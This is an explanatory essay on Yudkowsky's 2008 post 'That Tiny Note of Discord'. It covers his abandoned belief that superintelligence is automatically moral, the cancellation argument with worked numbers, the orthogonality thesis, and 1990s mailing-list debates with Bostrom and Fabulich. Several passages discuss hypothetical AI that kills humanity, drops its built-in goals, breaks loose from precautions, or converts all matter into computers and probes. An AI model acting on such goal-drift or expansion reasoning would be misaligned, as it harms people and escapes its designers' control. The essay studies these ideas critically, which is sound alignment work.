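# "That Tiny Note of Discord": Yudkowsky on the small inconsistency that began to undo an early belief about AI

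## The belief that a superintelligence would be moral

*That Tiny Note of Discord* is a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. In it he looks back on his teenage belief that any superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human at every kind of thinking) would find out what is right and do it. This belief can be called automatic morality. By his account, he began to doubt it in 2000 because of an objection that seemed minor at the time. This was the first step in a long reversal, and Yudkowsky is now a leading advocate of nearly the opposite view, that superintelligence would by default kill everyone.

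The archive at GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of the community blog Less Wrong, dates "That Tiny Note of Discord" to 23 September 2008, four days after "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", in which Yudkowsky sets out the belief. Both posts first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky (2008) explains on his website that he was making himself publish daily in those years, and he later moved the old posts to Less Wrong to give the new site some content. "That Tiny Note of Discord" is the sixth of twelve posts in his autobiographical series *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, which he posted there as a set in 2017 with an introduction by Rob Bensinger. The book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) also contains the series.

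### Yudkowsky in the late 1990s

Yudkowsky was a teenager for most of the period from 1996 to 2000, when he wanted someone, preferably himself, to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he never attended college and taught himself. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another post in the series, Yudkowsky recalls that in 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve its own design would soon far surpass its makers. He knew at once that he would spend his life bringing one about.

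Yudkowsky traces this belief to a reverence for intelligence that went back to childhood. His parents kept telling him that experience mattered more, and he concluded that people who disparaged intelligence did not understand it. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since being clever and being good are different things, he took the question as more disparagement. He had built his own code of ethics by thinking, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about when to cooperate) to a chimpanzee. From this he concluded directly that superintelligence implies "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that ethics takes some intelligence, but his conclusion needs the further claim that enough intelligence brings ethics with it, which the example doesn't support.

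He also thought time was short, because weapons based on nanotechnology might arrive before superintelligence. He expected no further trouble if humanity survived until the Singularity, his word for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls thinking that a superintelligence would be too smart to be corrupted or lost. On that view, the main danger was delay. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

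Ben Goertzel's account in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* does not fit this picture well. Goertzel was trying to build a general AI at Webmind in New York, and he recalls that Yudkowsky visited in 2000 and urged the company to stop, or failing that to think hard about safety. Goertzel wrote this about 25 years later, in reply to a book he disagrees with. But Yudkowsky also dates his first doubt to 2000, so both recollections may be right, and "as fast as possible" probably describes the Yudkowsky of 1997 better than the one who visited Webmind.

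### The cancellation argument

An intuition about chimpanzees did not satisfy him for long. He wanted a proof that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the one he came up with. He names his past selves by year, so the believer here is Eliezer1997. The reconstruction comes with a warning: Yudkowsky says that he does not trust his own reassembly of these old pieces, and he refuses to reread what he wrote at the time. (A formal version of the argument from 1999 does survive.)

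Eliezer1997 starts by asking whether life has any meaning, and admits that he does not know. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility cannot favour one choice over another. He can therefore ignore it and act as if life were known to have a meaning. Humans are still arguing about what that meaning is, so he concludes that the problem is probably too hard for them and that they need a superintelligence to solve it. The last step, which he did not think to state, is that the superintelligence will be unable to find the answer without acting on it.

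The part about ignoring meaninglessness is the cancellation argument, and it is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and let V(a) be the value of an act a if it does. If life has no meaning, every act is worth 0. The expected value of an act is its average value over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

EV(a) = p·V(a) + (1 − p)·0 = p·V(a)

For two acts a and b, the difference is

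EV(a) − EV(b) = p·(V(a) − V(b))

As long as p is above zero, it only scales the difference. It never changes which act comes out ahead.

Suppose that building a superintelligence is worth 10 and holding off is worth 4 if life has meaning, and that both are worth 0 if it doesn't. For someone who is 90% confident that life has meaning, building has an expected value of 9 and holding off 3.6. For someone who gives it a 1% chance, the values are 0.10 and 0.04. Building wins by the same ratio, so the near-nihilist should do what the believer does. The two options tie only if the probability that life has meaning is zero, in which case no choice matters.

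The arithmetic is fine, and people often reason this way. Someone choosing between two umbrellas can ignore the chance that it stays dry. But the 10 and the 4 are invented, and the cancellation doesn't support them. It shows which possibilities Eliezer1997 can leave out of the comparison. His case for building a superintelligence depends on the separate claim that it would discover the meaning of life and act on it.

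Yudkowsky had an answer for people who thought a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either they meant that wiping out humanity is right, which there was no reason to believe, or they meant that nothing is right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting to the project.

Eliezer1997 had a stranger answer to the objection that nobody can get an "ought" out of pure logic, because "ought" statements only follow from other "ought" statements. He replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since causes only come from other causes and real things from other real things. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems", thought they were probably linked, and guessed that the solution lay in new physics, probably quantum mechanics and maybe tiny loops in time. He believed human brains could not grasp any of this, which gave him one more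 reason to build something that could. The older Yudkowsky is scathing about this reasoning, and writes that relating one thing you do not understand to another will not get you a right answer about either.

### Where the argument fails

Yudkowsky says the argument has more flaws than he can count, but he names two. One is that he thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain in larger or smaller amounts, so that a meaningless life contains none. In decision theory, a utility function is only a way of recording preferences. Adding 50 to every number in it, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged, much as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. The zero point is a convention, so "life is meaningless" cannot mean that utility equals zero.

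He adds that the argument works just as well with 100 in place of 0. In the example, with p at 1%, building then scores 99.10, still higher than the 99.04 for holding off. So the possibility that everything is deeply and equally meaningful would not affect the choice either.

What the cancellation really needs is that all acts have the *same* value if life is meaningless, whatever that value is. Thinking of utility as a stuff makes this look automatic: no meaning, so no utility, so zeros all the way down. Once utility stands for preferences it is no longer automatic, because people might go on preferring some things to others in a meaningless universe. Let W(a) be the value of an act in that case. The difference between two acts is now

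EV(a) − EV(b) = p·(V(a) − V(b)) + (1 − p)·(W(a) − W(b))

and the second term vanishes only if W(a) = W(b). Say that building is worth −5 in the meaningless case, because it might kill people who would rather live, and holding off is worth 0. At p = 0.9 building still wins, 8.5 to 3.6. At p = 0.1 it loses, −3.5 to 0.4. The ranking flips at p = 5/11, or about 45%, and the near-nihilist and the believer no longer agree on what to do. The objection of 2000 went in at exactly this spot. The cancellation survives only for a decision-maker who cares about nothing except objective rightness, and few people fit that description.

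The other flaw is more serious. Eliezer1997 thought of "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Yudkowsky later concluded that he had equated an argument that compels every possible mind with what humans mean by "right", without noticing the assumption, let alone defending it. Nobody has shown that any argument compels all minds, and one that did might compel them to do something horrible. If a proof led every mind that understood it to turn planets into gravel, people would call that a disaster, and the strength of the proof would not make it right.

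Without this assumption, Eliezer1997's answer to the people worried about extinction fails. He gave them two options, that killing everyone is right or that nothing is right. He left out what most of them presumably had in mind, that killing everyone is wrong and a superintelligence might do it anyway.

It seems odd that Yudkowsky missed this, since he prided himself on demolishing bad arguments. He explains that he applied a double standard, asking whether he was allowed to believe conclusions he liked and whether he was forced to believe ones he disliked. The cancellation argument also gave him an excuse not to define "meaning" or "intelligence" carefully, because he thought he had proved that the meaningless case was not worth considering. He already distrusted formal definitions, having seen AI researchers and philosophers use them to change the subject. With so many lives at stake, he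 felt he had to press on with the best concepts he had.

### The dispute since

Yudkowsky now rejects this belief and defends the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): with some caveats, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions the old belief only briefly in its introduction. It says that Yudkowsky began trying to build superintelligence in 2000 and realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily turn out friendly, but it leaves out the reasoning about meaning. (MIRI's history describes this realisation as taking place over 2000 to 2003.) According to the online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book also addresses whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that the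 right thing is to help everyone flourish.

*Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the fuller argument. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a mind that can work out how to make enormous numbers of tiny titanium cubes, and would do so if paid enough. They then describe a second mind, just as clever, that wants cubes and acts on the same calculations without payment. This mind could pass a written exam on ethics, probably with better marks than any human. It would know which action is the most moral and then take the one that makes the most cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the argument concerns which minds are possible, and that how easily a given training method produces one goal or another is a separate matter.

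Some philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least slightly motivated to do it. Yudkowsky considers the rejection of this view part of the orthogonality thesis. When he put the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, he listed "moral internalism is false" next to the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan accepted that claim, found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing.

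The titanium cube example does not refute internalism, because it assumes that a mind can fully grasp what is right without being moved by it, which is the point in dispute. An internalist can say that the cube-maker makes no moral judgements and only predicts what people call right, much as a colour-blind physicist can predict what people call red. But if, as this reply implies, a system can be superintelligent without making the kind of moral judgements that motivate, then even if internalism is true, it does not follow that a superintelligence would be moral.

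*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment as a social contract, comes closer to what Eliezer1997 believed. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. This outcome requires both real moral truths and an AI that is a genuine moral agent, and the paper presents it as one of two possible scenarios. The paper also grants that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that praise and blame make sense only for this reason. The superintelligence that Eliezer1997 imagined would have had no choice about being moral.

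## What the post recounts

The story starts in 2000, three years after the argument about meaning. In the version of the post at Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes Eliezer2000 as much the same person as before, still sure he has proved that building a superintelligence is right if anything is. He cared especially about one consequence of the proof, that no person or country had a legitimate reason to fight over a project that was simply right. He found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid, and he could not have dismissed it by saying that his side had got there first.

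The post takes its title from his next thought, that perhaps some people would want an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless".

### From the objection to a fallback morality

He had a reply at once. If life is meaningless then nothing is right, so respecting what people want isn't right either. This follows from his premises, and Yudkowsky calls it the obvious dodge. Eliezer2000 didn't settle for it, partly because of his self-image: he saw himself as a dutiful rationalist who follows a line of inquiry to the end. (Yudkowsky adds that he later found a good many lines of inquiry that he had somehow not followed.)

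He later saw that the dodge misses the problem. Perhaps nobody would be wrong to ignore these preferences in a meaningless universe, but people still have them. Somebody who wants to stay alive whether or not life has a meaning already has a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect that wish. So there was a conflict of interest after all, and it would do damage even if life does have a meaning, because people fighting over the project are not getting the right things done.

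This is why the cancellation argument did not help him. It let him ignore outcomes in the meaningless case, but the quarrel happens now, before anybody knows which case is true, and it does harm in the meaningful case too. A Less Wrong wiki summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Tiny Note of Discord* calls what he noticed "a tiny inconsistency". He had claimed that nobody had grounds to oppose him, but an ordinary wish not to die is good grounds.

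The problem still looked minor. But Eliezer2000 was a perfectionist, and his theory had until then seemed to resolve every question of justice and morality, so he thought even a small flaw was worth fixing. He justified the time by thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die, even in a meaningless universe. Eliezer2000 felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not come to regret it, and that their help should really do what they think it does. Yudkowsky has trouble naming this sentiment, and the closest comparison he can find is the Old Testament ban on boiling a young goat in its mother's milk.

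Yudkowsky writes that the idea that Atkins need never find out occurred to him only as the sort of thing a villain would think. He had a stock answer to it anyway, which was that people are imperfect liars and somebody might invent a real lie detector in the next thirty years. His rule was to be ready at any moment for the whole world to hear his thoughts. A commenter named Tom wondered whether this would have been wise for someone in the year 1200 who had just discovered scientific materialism. Yudkowsky replied that the thoughts may offend people, so long as they give nobody a justified complaint. By 2008 he had relaxed the rule and aimed only to be able to pass a lie detector test on professional matters, with anyone willing to take one too.

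Yudkowsky could have been honest with Atkins without solving the problem, by telling him that the world had no time for it or that nobody could solve it. He didn't, he explains, because he had only just thought of the issue and had no idea it would be hard.

So he began to ask how to specify a fallback morality, meaning goals for the AI to act on if superintelligences turn out not to get their motives from pure logic. He already knew to avoid some beginners' mistakes, such as giving an AI only one great moral principle or assuming that labeling a piece of code "happiness" defines happiness for the machine. For the first time, he was trying to work out how to put a morality into a machine without relying on a mysterious rightness to do it for him.

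### What the objection does to the arithmetic

Eliezer2000 saw the trouble as a conflict between people, but a preference not to die in a meaningless universe also undermines the calculation for anyone who holds it. The earlier example put the harm of building AI in such a universe at only 5. Someone with this preference may put it far higher, and then a small doubt is enough to change the decision.

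Suppose that, if life has meaning, building a superintelligence is worth 10 and waiting is worth 5. If it has none, building is worth −100, because the AI kills everyone, and waiting is worth 0. Then

EV(build) = 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

EV(wait) = 5p

| Probability that life has meaning (p) | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −45 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 4.95 |

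Waiting gives up 5 in the meaningful case and avoids a loss of 100 in the other, so building is better only when the odds of the meaningful case exceed 20 to 1, which puts p above 100/105, or about 0.95. If the loss were 1,000, the odds would have to exceed 200 to 1.

Yudkowsky gives no figures, and these are only illustrations. They also assume that doing right and getting what one wants can be measured on the same scale, so that enough of one can outweigh some of the other. Eliezer1997 might well have rejected that assumption. If rightness always takes priority over preference, any p above zero favours building. But the people Eliezer2000 had started to worry about need not rank the two that way.

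### The lessons Yudkowsky draws

Yudkowsky credits perfectionism with getting him started. The flaw seemed tiny to him, and he could have ignored it, as someone content with a nearly perfect theory presumably would have.

He then argues that his motives made no difference to what he learned, because "Actions screen off justifications". "Screen off" is a term from probability. Once you know that a pavement is icy, learning that the night was cold doesn't help you predict whether you will slip. Similarly, once somebody has worked through a problem in detail, their reason for doing so has no further effect on the skill they gain. Eliezer2000 got better at thinking about AI morality even though he was trying to patch a false theory, whereas Eliezer1996 had arguments for skipping the details and so got no practice.

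Yudkowsky is addressing would-be builders of AI who have clever reasons for not thinking about Friendly AI, his name for AI that its designers deliberately make good for people. One excuse is that safety work wastes time when humanity may wipe itself out before anyone builds an AI. He says that people who offer this excuse basically aren't interested in the problem. A reader found this unfair because they had once reasoned this way while being very interested. Yudkowsky's own history supports the reader's point. In the next post, Eliezer2001 is working on Friendly AI full time and still insisting that time is short.

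The lesson in the title is that a shattering truth may first appear as a small question that is easy to dismiss. Lara Foster, a commenter, doubted that the question was small, because wondering whether life is meaningless seemed to her "a huge epiphany". But another commenter, Valter, pointed out that Eliezer1997 had already allowed for a meaningless universe. He had missed the narrower point that people might go on wanting things in it.

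Valter was more puzzled that anyone had expected a single meaning for everybody, when even happiness could mean one's own or someone else's. Yudkowsky answered that right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness that was a fact like any other. He compared this to the way some philosophers talk about the redness of red, and said their example had helped make his mistake look respectable.

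Praising perfectionism is in some tension with saying that motives don't matter, since perfectionism is a motive. The two claims are consistent if a motive affects whether somebody does the work but stops mattering once the work is under way. Even that slightly understates the role of motives, because Eliezer2000 set out to repair his theory, and this aim affected what he examined and what he left alone for the next two years.

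### A fallback that protected the old plans

Yudkowsky told the rest of the story in three posts, which GreaterWrong dates to 24, 25 and 30 September 2008. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that Eliezer2001 had still not admitted that Eliezer1997 was wrong about anything important, and thought he was improving the old strategy by adding a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life is meaningless.

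The contingency plan made it easier for Yudkowsky to doubt his theory of morality. Before, if the theory was wrong, the whole project was a catastrophe. With a fallback, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, then a 20% chance, without having to accept the whole error at once.

Yudkowsky's plans hardly changed. He had formed them when he thought any superintelligence would do, built by any method that seemed like it might work, and preferably by trying all such methods at once in something like a Manhattan Project. He gave up a 1999 scheme for an open-source project of that kind, but he still wanted to share all information and intended to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. Instead of rethinking this, he went over his old arguments about how hard it is for governments to ban or control a technology. He still thinks those arguments are more or less correct,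 but they had nothing to do with whether his own project was ready.

The sums above show how this can happen. With a loss of 100 at stake, a 10% doubt is enough to make waiting the better choice. But suppose Eliezer2001 trusts his fallback morality to prevent most of the harm, so that building in the meaningless case loses only 10. At p = 0.8, building now scores 6 and waiting scores 4. He can admit up to a one-in-three chance of being wrong without changing his plan. This depends on the fallback working, and he did not yet know how to make one that worked.

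Looking back, Yudkowsky thinks he should have declared what he calls "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire" when one of his basic assumptions turned out to be unsound. He would then have stopped relying on everything that depended on it and thought the matter through again from scratch. He argues that a run of small changes of opinion is dangerous because no single change is large enough to suggest that the plans need to change, and each leaves time to repair the arguments for them. In his view, his mistake was to keep finding new reasons for the same strategy. He does not consider it a mistake in itself to move from 10% to 20% if the evidence comes in that way.

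### How the belief broke

In 2002, an idea that came from fiction caused the collapse. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, but he has no doubt about which idea it was.

Yudkowsky had been writing a paper on how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether his design for an AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers to build, because they wouldn't understand it. He now regards this as an excuse, like supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because you don't understand flight.

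Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that reaches back through time and forces a certain outcome. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen first, and so does A, which leads to B. The effect steers events, though it has no mind and did not evolve. He had seen human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third example led him to ask what all three had in common. His answer was the optimization process, which is anything that narrows the future to a small range of outcomes, whatever those outcomes are.

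AI researchers already said that intelligence is about achieving goals, but Yudkowsky explains that the word "goal" still brought to mind a person-like agent, one that could wonder whether its goals were good or realise that its programmers meant something else. The device in the story simply produces whatever outcome it is set to produce, with no further step at which it could reconsider. This was fatal to automatic morality, because once he pictured an AI as a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, plus a ranking of the outcomes, he could see that a different ranking would lead to an entirely different future. Until then he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, without being sure that a superintelligence could really fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips.

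He also saw what he had missed for six years about his own design from the 1990s. The machine was supposed to start with no goals and reason its way to some. As far as the design made sense at all, he writes, it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and humanity would have died for nothing. This is presumably because tools are useful whatever the goal turns out to be, so a machine that never finds a goal would keep making them.

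A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including Roko's own, are not optimization processes of this sort, and gave the example of a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that the program maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that alternation. Roko answered that on this definition everything maximises something, which makes the claim trivial. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected-utility maximizers but said that the insight stood regardless. He seems right, because he needed only one possible superintelligence that steers towards a worthless outcome to give up automatic morality, even if other minds work differently.

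In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes finally halting his plan to build an AI. He refused to flatter himself that he had almost destroyed the world. He also refused to excuse himself because he had never had any code to run, since he had intended to build the AI. He had to say "I'm not ready", and he recalls how much status people lose by saying that in a field that respects those who have code, or at least a plan to write some once they get funding. The deeper reason he had not said it earlier was that he had never felt that failure could really happen. He had constructed careful arguments for tolerating the risk, and now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me" however good the arguments were.

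One commenter asked how far back the rethinking had gone and whether AI was still the best route. They quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but nobody was giving it enough attention to fund it.

Legg thought the new policy was risky. He argued that someone who tries to solve the safety problem without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and will probably finish after someone else has built a powerful AI. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing first with a plan that isn't known to lead to a good outcome. That is a good reason not to launch such a system, but it doesn't address Legg's worry about missing things.

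### What readers objected to in 2008

In the comments on the original post, a reader called Ben disliked Yudkowsky's habit of writing about "Eliezer2000" as if he were somebody else. Ben suggested that Yudkowsky should accept that he had made these mistakes himself, and that distancing himself from his past self would make him overconfident in his current beliefs. Another reader defended the distance, arguing that Yudkowsky had rejected an old way of thinking as well as the opinions it produced.

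Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had ever felt the certainty Ben described. He remembered adopting a tone of sober scientific modesty while privately considering the matter proven beyond reasonable doubt. From this he had learned not to congratulate himself on humility unless he had real doubts and was preparing fallback plans for them. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove the worry, because Eliezer2001 had a fallback plan and was still badly wrong.

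Phil Goetz thought Yudkowsky was wrong to call the change a patch. He expected the story to end in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's later proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In Goetz's view, this proposal abandons the possibility of an objective morality. The AI could get better at achieving people's deepest aims but could never improve the aims themselves, so any moral flaw in them would be permanent.

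Yudkowsky replied that Goetz was still looking for a mysterious essence of rightness, something that could be right even if the whole human species judged morality by the wrong standard. Goetz answered that natural selection keeps organisms close to the genomes that work without any organism knowing how, and that a similar process may have kept human morality close to what is good. Goetz argued that replacing that process without understanding it would be reckless.

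The charge doesn't fit the fallback morality of 2000, which applied only if there was no objective morality to find. It is stronger against the later proposal, although the analogy is weak. Selection favours whatever reproduces, and Goetz gave no reason to think that a similar process would favour what is good over what merely spreads.

A commenter who was almost certainly Richard Hollerith described a different way out of the belief. He had once shared it, and remembered using the obvious dodge on his roommate in 1994. He thought Yudkowsky would eventually have had to give it up while designing the AI, because programming a search for objective morality requires specifying what counts as finding it, which means choosing the standard the search was supposed to discover. People seem able to look for things they cannot define, but only because they already have preferences that nobody can fully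 put into words.

This is a better objection than the one Yudkowsky started with, at least for an engineer. It doesn't depend on what anyone would want in a meaningless universe, and it applies even if objective morality exists. It did not lead Hollerith to Friendly AI, though. He proposed turning all the matter within reach into computers and self-copying space probes that would convert more matter, and he granted that this would benefit nobody except as a means to further ends. Salamon and Rayhawk, two other commenters, asked Yudkowsky whether Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster, or whether two fairly normal people might differ that much.

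## What messages from 1996 to 2001 show

Yudkowsky wrote the series from memory, avoiding his old writing, and he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that people who were there had already corrected him once. But much of that writing survives in the archive of the Extropians mailing list, where people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition argued by email. The messages are dated, so readers can check his account against them.

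In the earliest relevant message, *Re: Singularity-worship*, sent on 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, assured another member that "the Powers will be ethical". By "Powers" he meant superintelligences. He reasoned that any mind able to question all its goals would look for one that needs no further justification, much as people look for a First Cause. He called this goal the Meaning of Life. Since he hadn't found it, he had adopted the "Interim Meaning" of finding it through the Singularity, and he thought a Power might well reason the same way. He wrote that the Powers will know if our lives have an objective meaning, and that if our lives have none, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

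This fits the belief he describes in 2008, but that last remark complicates his account. In the 2008 post, he says it first occurred to him in 2000 that people might not want an AI to kill them even if life is meaningless. But in 1996 he had already pictured an AI killing people in a meaningless universe and used what he later called the obvious dodge. He seems not to have considered that other people might object and act on their objections.

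### Bostrom's objections in 1998

Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at the London School of Economics, objected on 4 December 1998 in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* (Bostrom 1998). He disputed Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is, arguing that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people know even a few simple moral truths, he argued, it is no longer clear that they should cause a Singularity no matter what. For example, if it is morally better for the people now alive to survive into the new era, and waiting a year would greatly improve their chances, then humanity should wait.

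Bostrom also addressed the reply that human morality is an arbitrary product of evolution. He argued that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it is unsurprising if their meaning is related to human concerns. Yudkowsky came to a similar view ten years later, when he decided that he had confused what humans mean by "right" with whatever would compel every possible mind.

At the time, Yudkowsky answered that if human survival is the moral thing, the same reasoning will bind the superintelligences. If morality turned out not to bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it". Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. Some very intelligent humans are wicked, and he did not see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence should be able to recognise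 good and bad, but that what it did about them would depend on how much weight it gave to morality. This argument contains most of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put in its standard form 14 years later. He concluded that the builders should put in strong moral drives, tied to a morality that values human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December. He had plausible reasons. Anyone who tells a machine to value human survival has to define "human", and an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for billions of years, forbidden to upload their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom. Mistakes in the starting values might cancel out, but they might also build up. He gave a 1% chance that built-in constraints could bring about a "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. He wanted to program the AI to look for correct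 answers instead of giving it a particular set. This avoids the problem of specifying values only if correct answers exist and the AI acts on them once it finds them. Bostrom had just questioned whether an AI would act on them.

Bostrom had also said that people would want to make sure the superintelligences were kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. The next day, Bostrom (1998) wrote that even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival, people should do it anyway, "simply because we want to survive". He objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom and said he "would not vote for that policy".

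That is very close to the thought Yudkowsky remembers having in 2000. Bostrom has a preference that doesn't depend on what is right, and opposes Yudkowsky's policy because of it. Bostrom also offered an argument from Yudkowsky's own point of view, that a superintelligence should spare humans in case human life has great moral value, since doing so would take little effort. Bostrom conceded that humanity might be finished if the builders got the values wrong, but suggested safeguards, such as a clause that lets humans overrule the other rules by democratic decision. In another message that week, *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, Bostrom (1998) told the list member John Clark that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," and that the trick was to choose values that leave a superintelligence with no wish to hurt anyone.

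### The formal argument and Fabulich's reply

By 1999 Yudkowsky was calling the cancellation argument "a specific formal result". On 24 February, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, explained how it would work inside his interim goal system, the 1990s design for an AI with no initial goals. The AI considers two propositions:

P: some goal has a value other than zero

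not-P: every goal has a value of zero

The not-P branch cancels out, so the AI can act as if P were true. It now has a hypothetical goal, G, and knows only that G's value isn't zero. If the AI also has a general rule of thumb that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, then thinking about G is worth doing, which gives the AI a purpose that nobody gave it.

The formal version has a gap that is hard to see in the verbal one. P only rules out a value of zero for G, so the value could be negative, and G could be something to avoid. The derivation also doesn't require the AI to spare people while it looks for G.

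In the same message, Yudkowsky quoted a proposal from Bostrom that is almost the fallback morality of 2000, so he had seen the idea by February 1999. The builders would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but leave them free to think about morality. If there is an objective morality, they should discover it and change their values accordingly. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", though he would be a lot happier to get the same behaviour by adjusting what the AI knows. His complaint was about the engineering. He worried that an AI with both a built-in and a reasoned-out version of the same goal might go insane if the two conflicted.

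He then moved further away from built-in goals. On 25 February, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, suggested forgetting about objective morality, because an AI could run without initial goals whether morality was objective, subjective or "flat". He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all. Bostrom (1999), in a reply under the same heading, objected that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action. Bostrom had also proposed avoiding unintended consequences by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended them. His 28 February reply to another member, Billy Brown, quotes this proposal (Bostrom, 1999, *RE: Posthuman mind control*).

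In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) admitted on 26 February that he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI's goal system to last well into superintelligence. He had realised that day that an AI might redesign the system out of existence. He imagined two AIs with the same architecture and with precautions such as "Don't harm humans". Bostrom had given one the initial goal of maximising joy, and the other, Yudkowsky's own, used the interim goal system. He concluded that Bostrom's AI might lose its initial goal during the redesign, or break loose, whereas his own would probably keep its major precautions. He had admitted the error promptly, but he still thought his design compared well with Bostrom's. In 2002 he decided that it would have wiped out humanity.

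On 24 March 1999, Dan Fabulich found the flaw in the cancellation argument. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) pointed out that Yudkowsky had left out the possibility that goals have value *to somebody*. "My subjective goals are very real goals," he wrote, but they have value only to their owner. If so, value doesn't cancel out of the calculation, and two rational, moral people can both be right and still be in direct conflict.

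Fabulich's case takes one more term than Yudkowsky's. Let p be the probability that some things have objective value, and q the probability that value is only subjective. In the remaining cases nothing has value to anyone. If V(a) is the objective value of an act and Sᵢ(a) is its value to person i, the difference between two acts for that person is

EVᵢ(a) − EVᵢ(b) = p·(V(a) − V(b)) + q·(Sᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(b))

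The valueless cases cancel, as Yudkowsky said, but the subjective ones remain, and their values differ from person to person. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, and that building a superintelligence is objectively worth 10 and waiting is worth 4. An enthusiast for whom building is also subjectively worth 10, and waiting 0, gets 9 for building and 2 for waiting. Someone who expects the AI to use them for spare parts, Fabulich's example, might put the subjective value of building at −100. That person gets −35 for building and 2 for waiting, so the two disagree about whether to build even though neither has made a mistake.

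Yudkowsky (1999) replied within seven hours, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, but declined to go over the matter again, mostly because the old section on interim goal systems was out of date. He added that the system made no assumption about whether goals are relative to an observer. The AI assumes that one option is "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. Yudkowsky said he had "decoupled" the system from the concept of objective morality.

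That may explain whether the AI would run, but it doesn't answer Fabulich's question of why anybody should support building an AI that might take them apart and be correct, by its own standards, to do so. If the option is most correct only by the AI's standards, Fabulich has a stronger case for opposing the project.

### How the fallback developed

Hal Finney, another member of the list, raised the matter again in November. He wrote that for people who don't believe in an absolute morality, Yudkowsky's programme meant giving superintelligences a goal they could never achieve. He considered the programme highly dangerous and "one we might well oppose".

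On 25 November 1999, in *Re: SOC: Tractatus Theopoliticus*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he was considering an AI that would aim to act intelligently until it discovered an objective morality, and then perhaps switch. He said there might be a place for suggestions about what it should do "in a default case", but he thought they would be extremely dangerous and did not know how to ground them in anything outside himself. He also wasn't confident enough in his own picture of objective morality to be sure he could tell an AI what to look for. Yudkowsky had therefore already run into the difficulty that Hollerith later thought would eventually have forced him to give up the belief.

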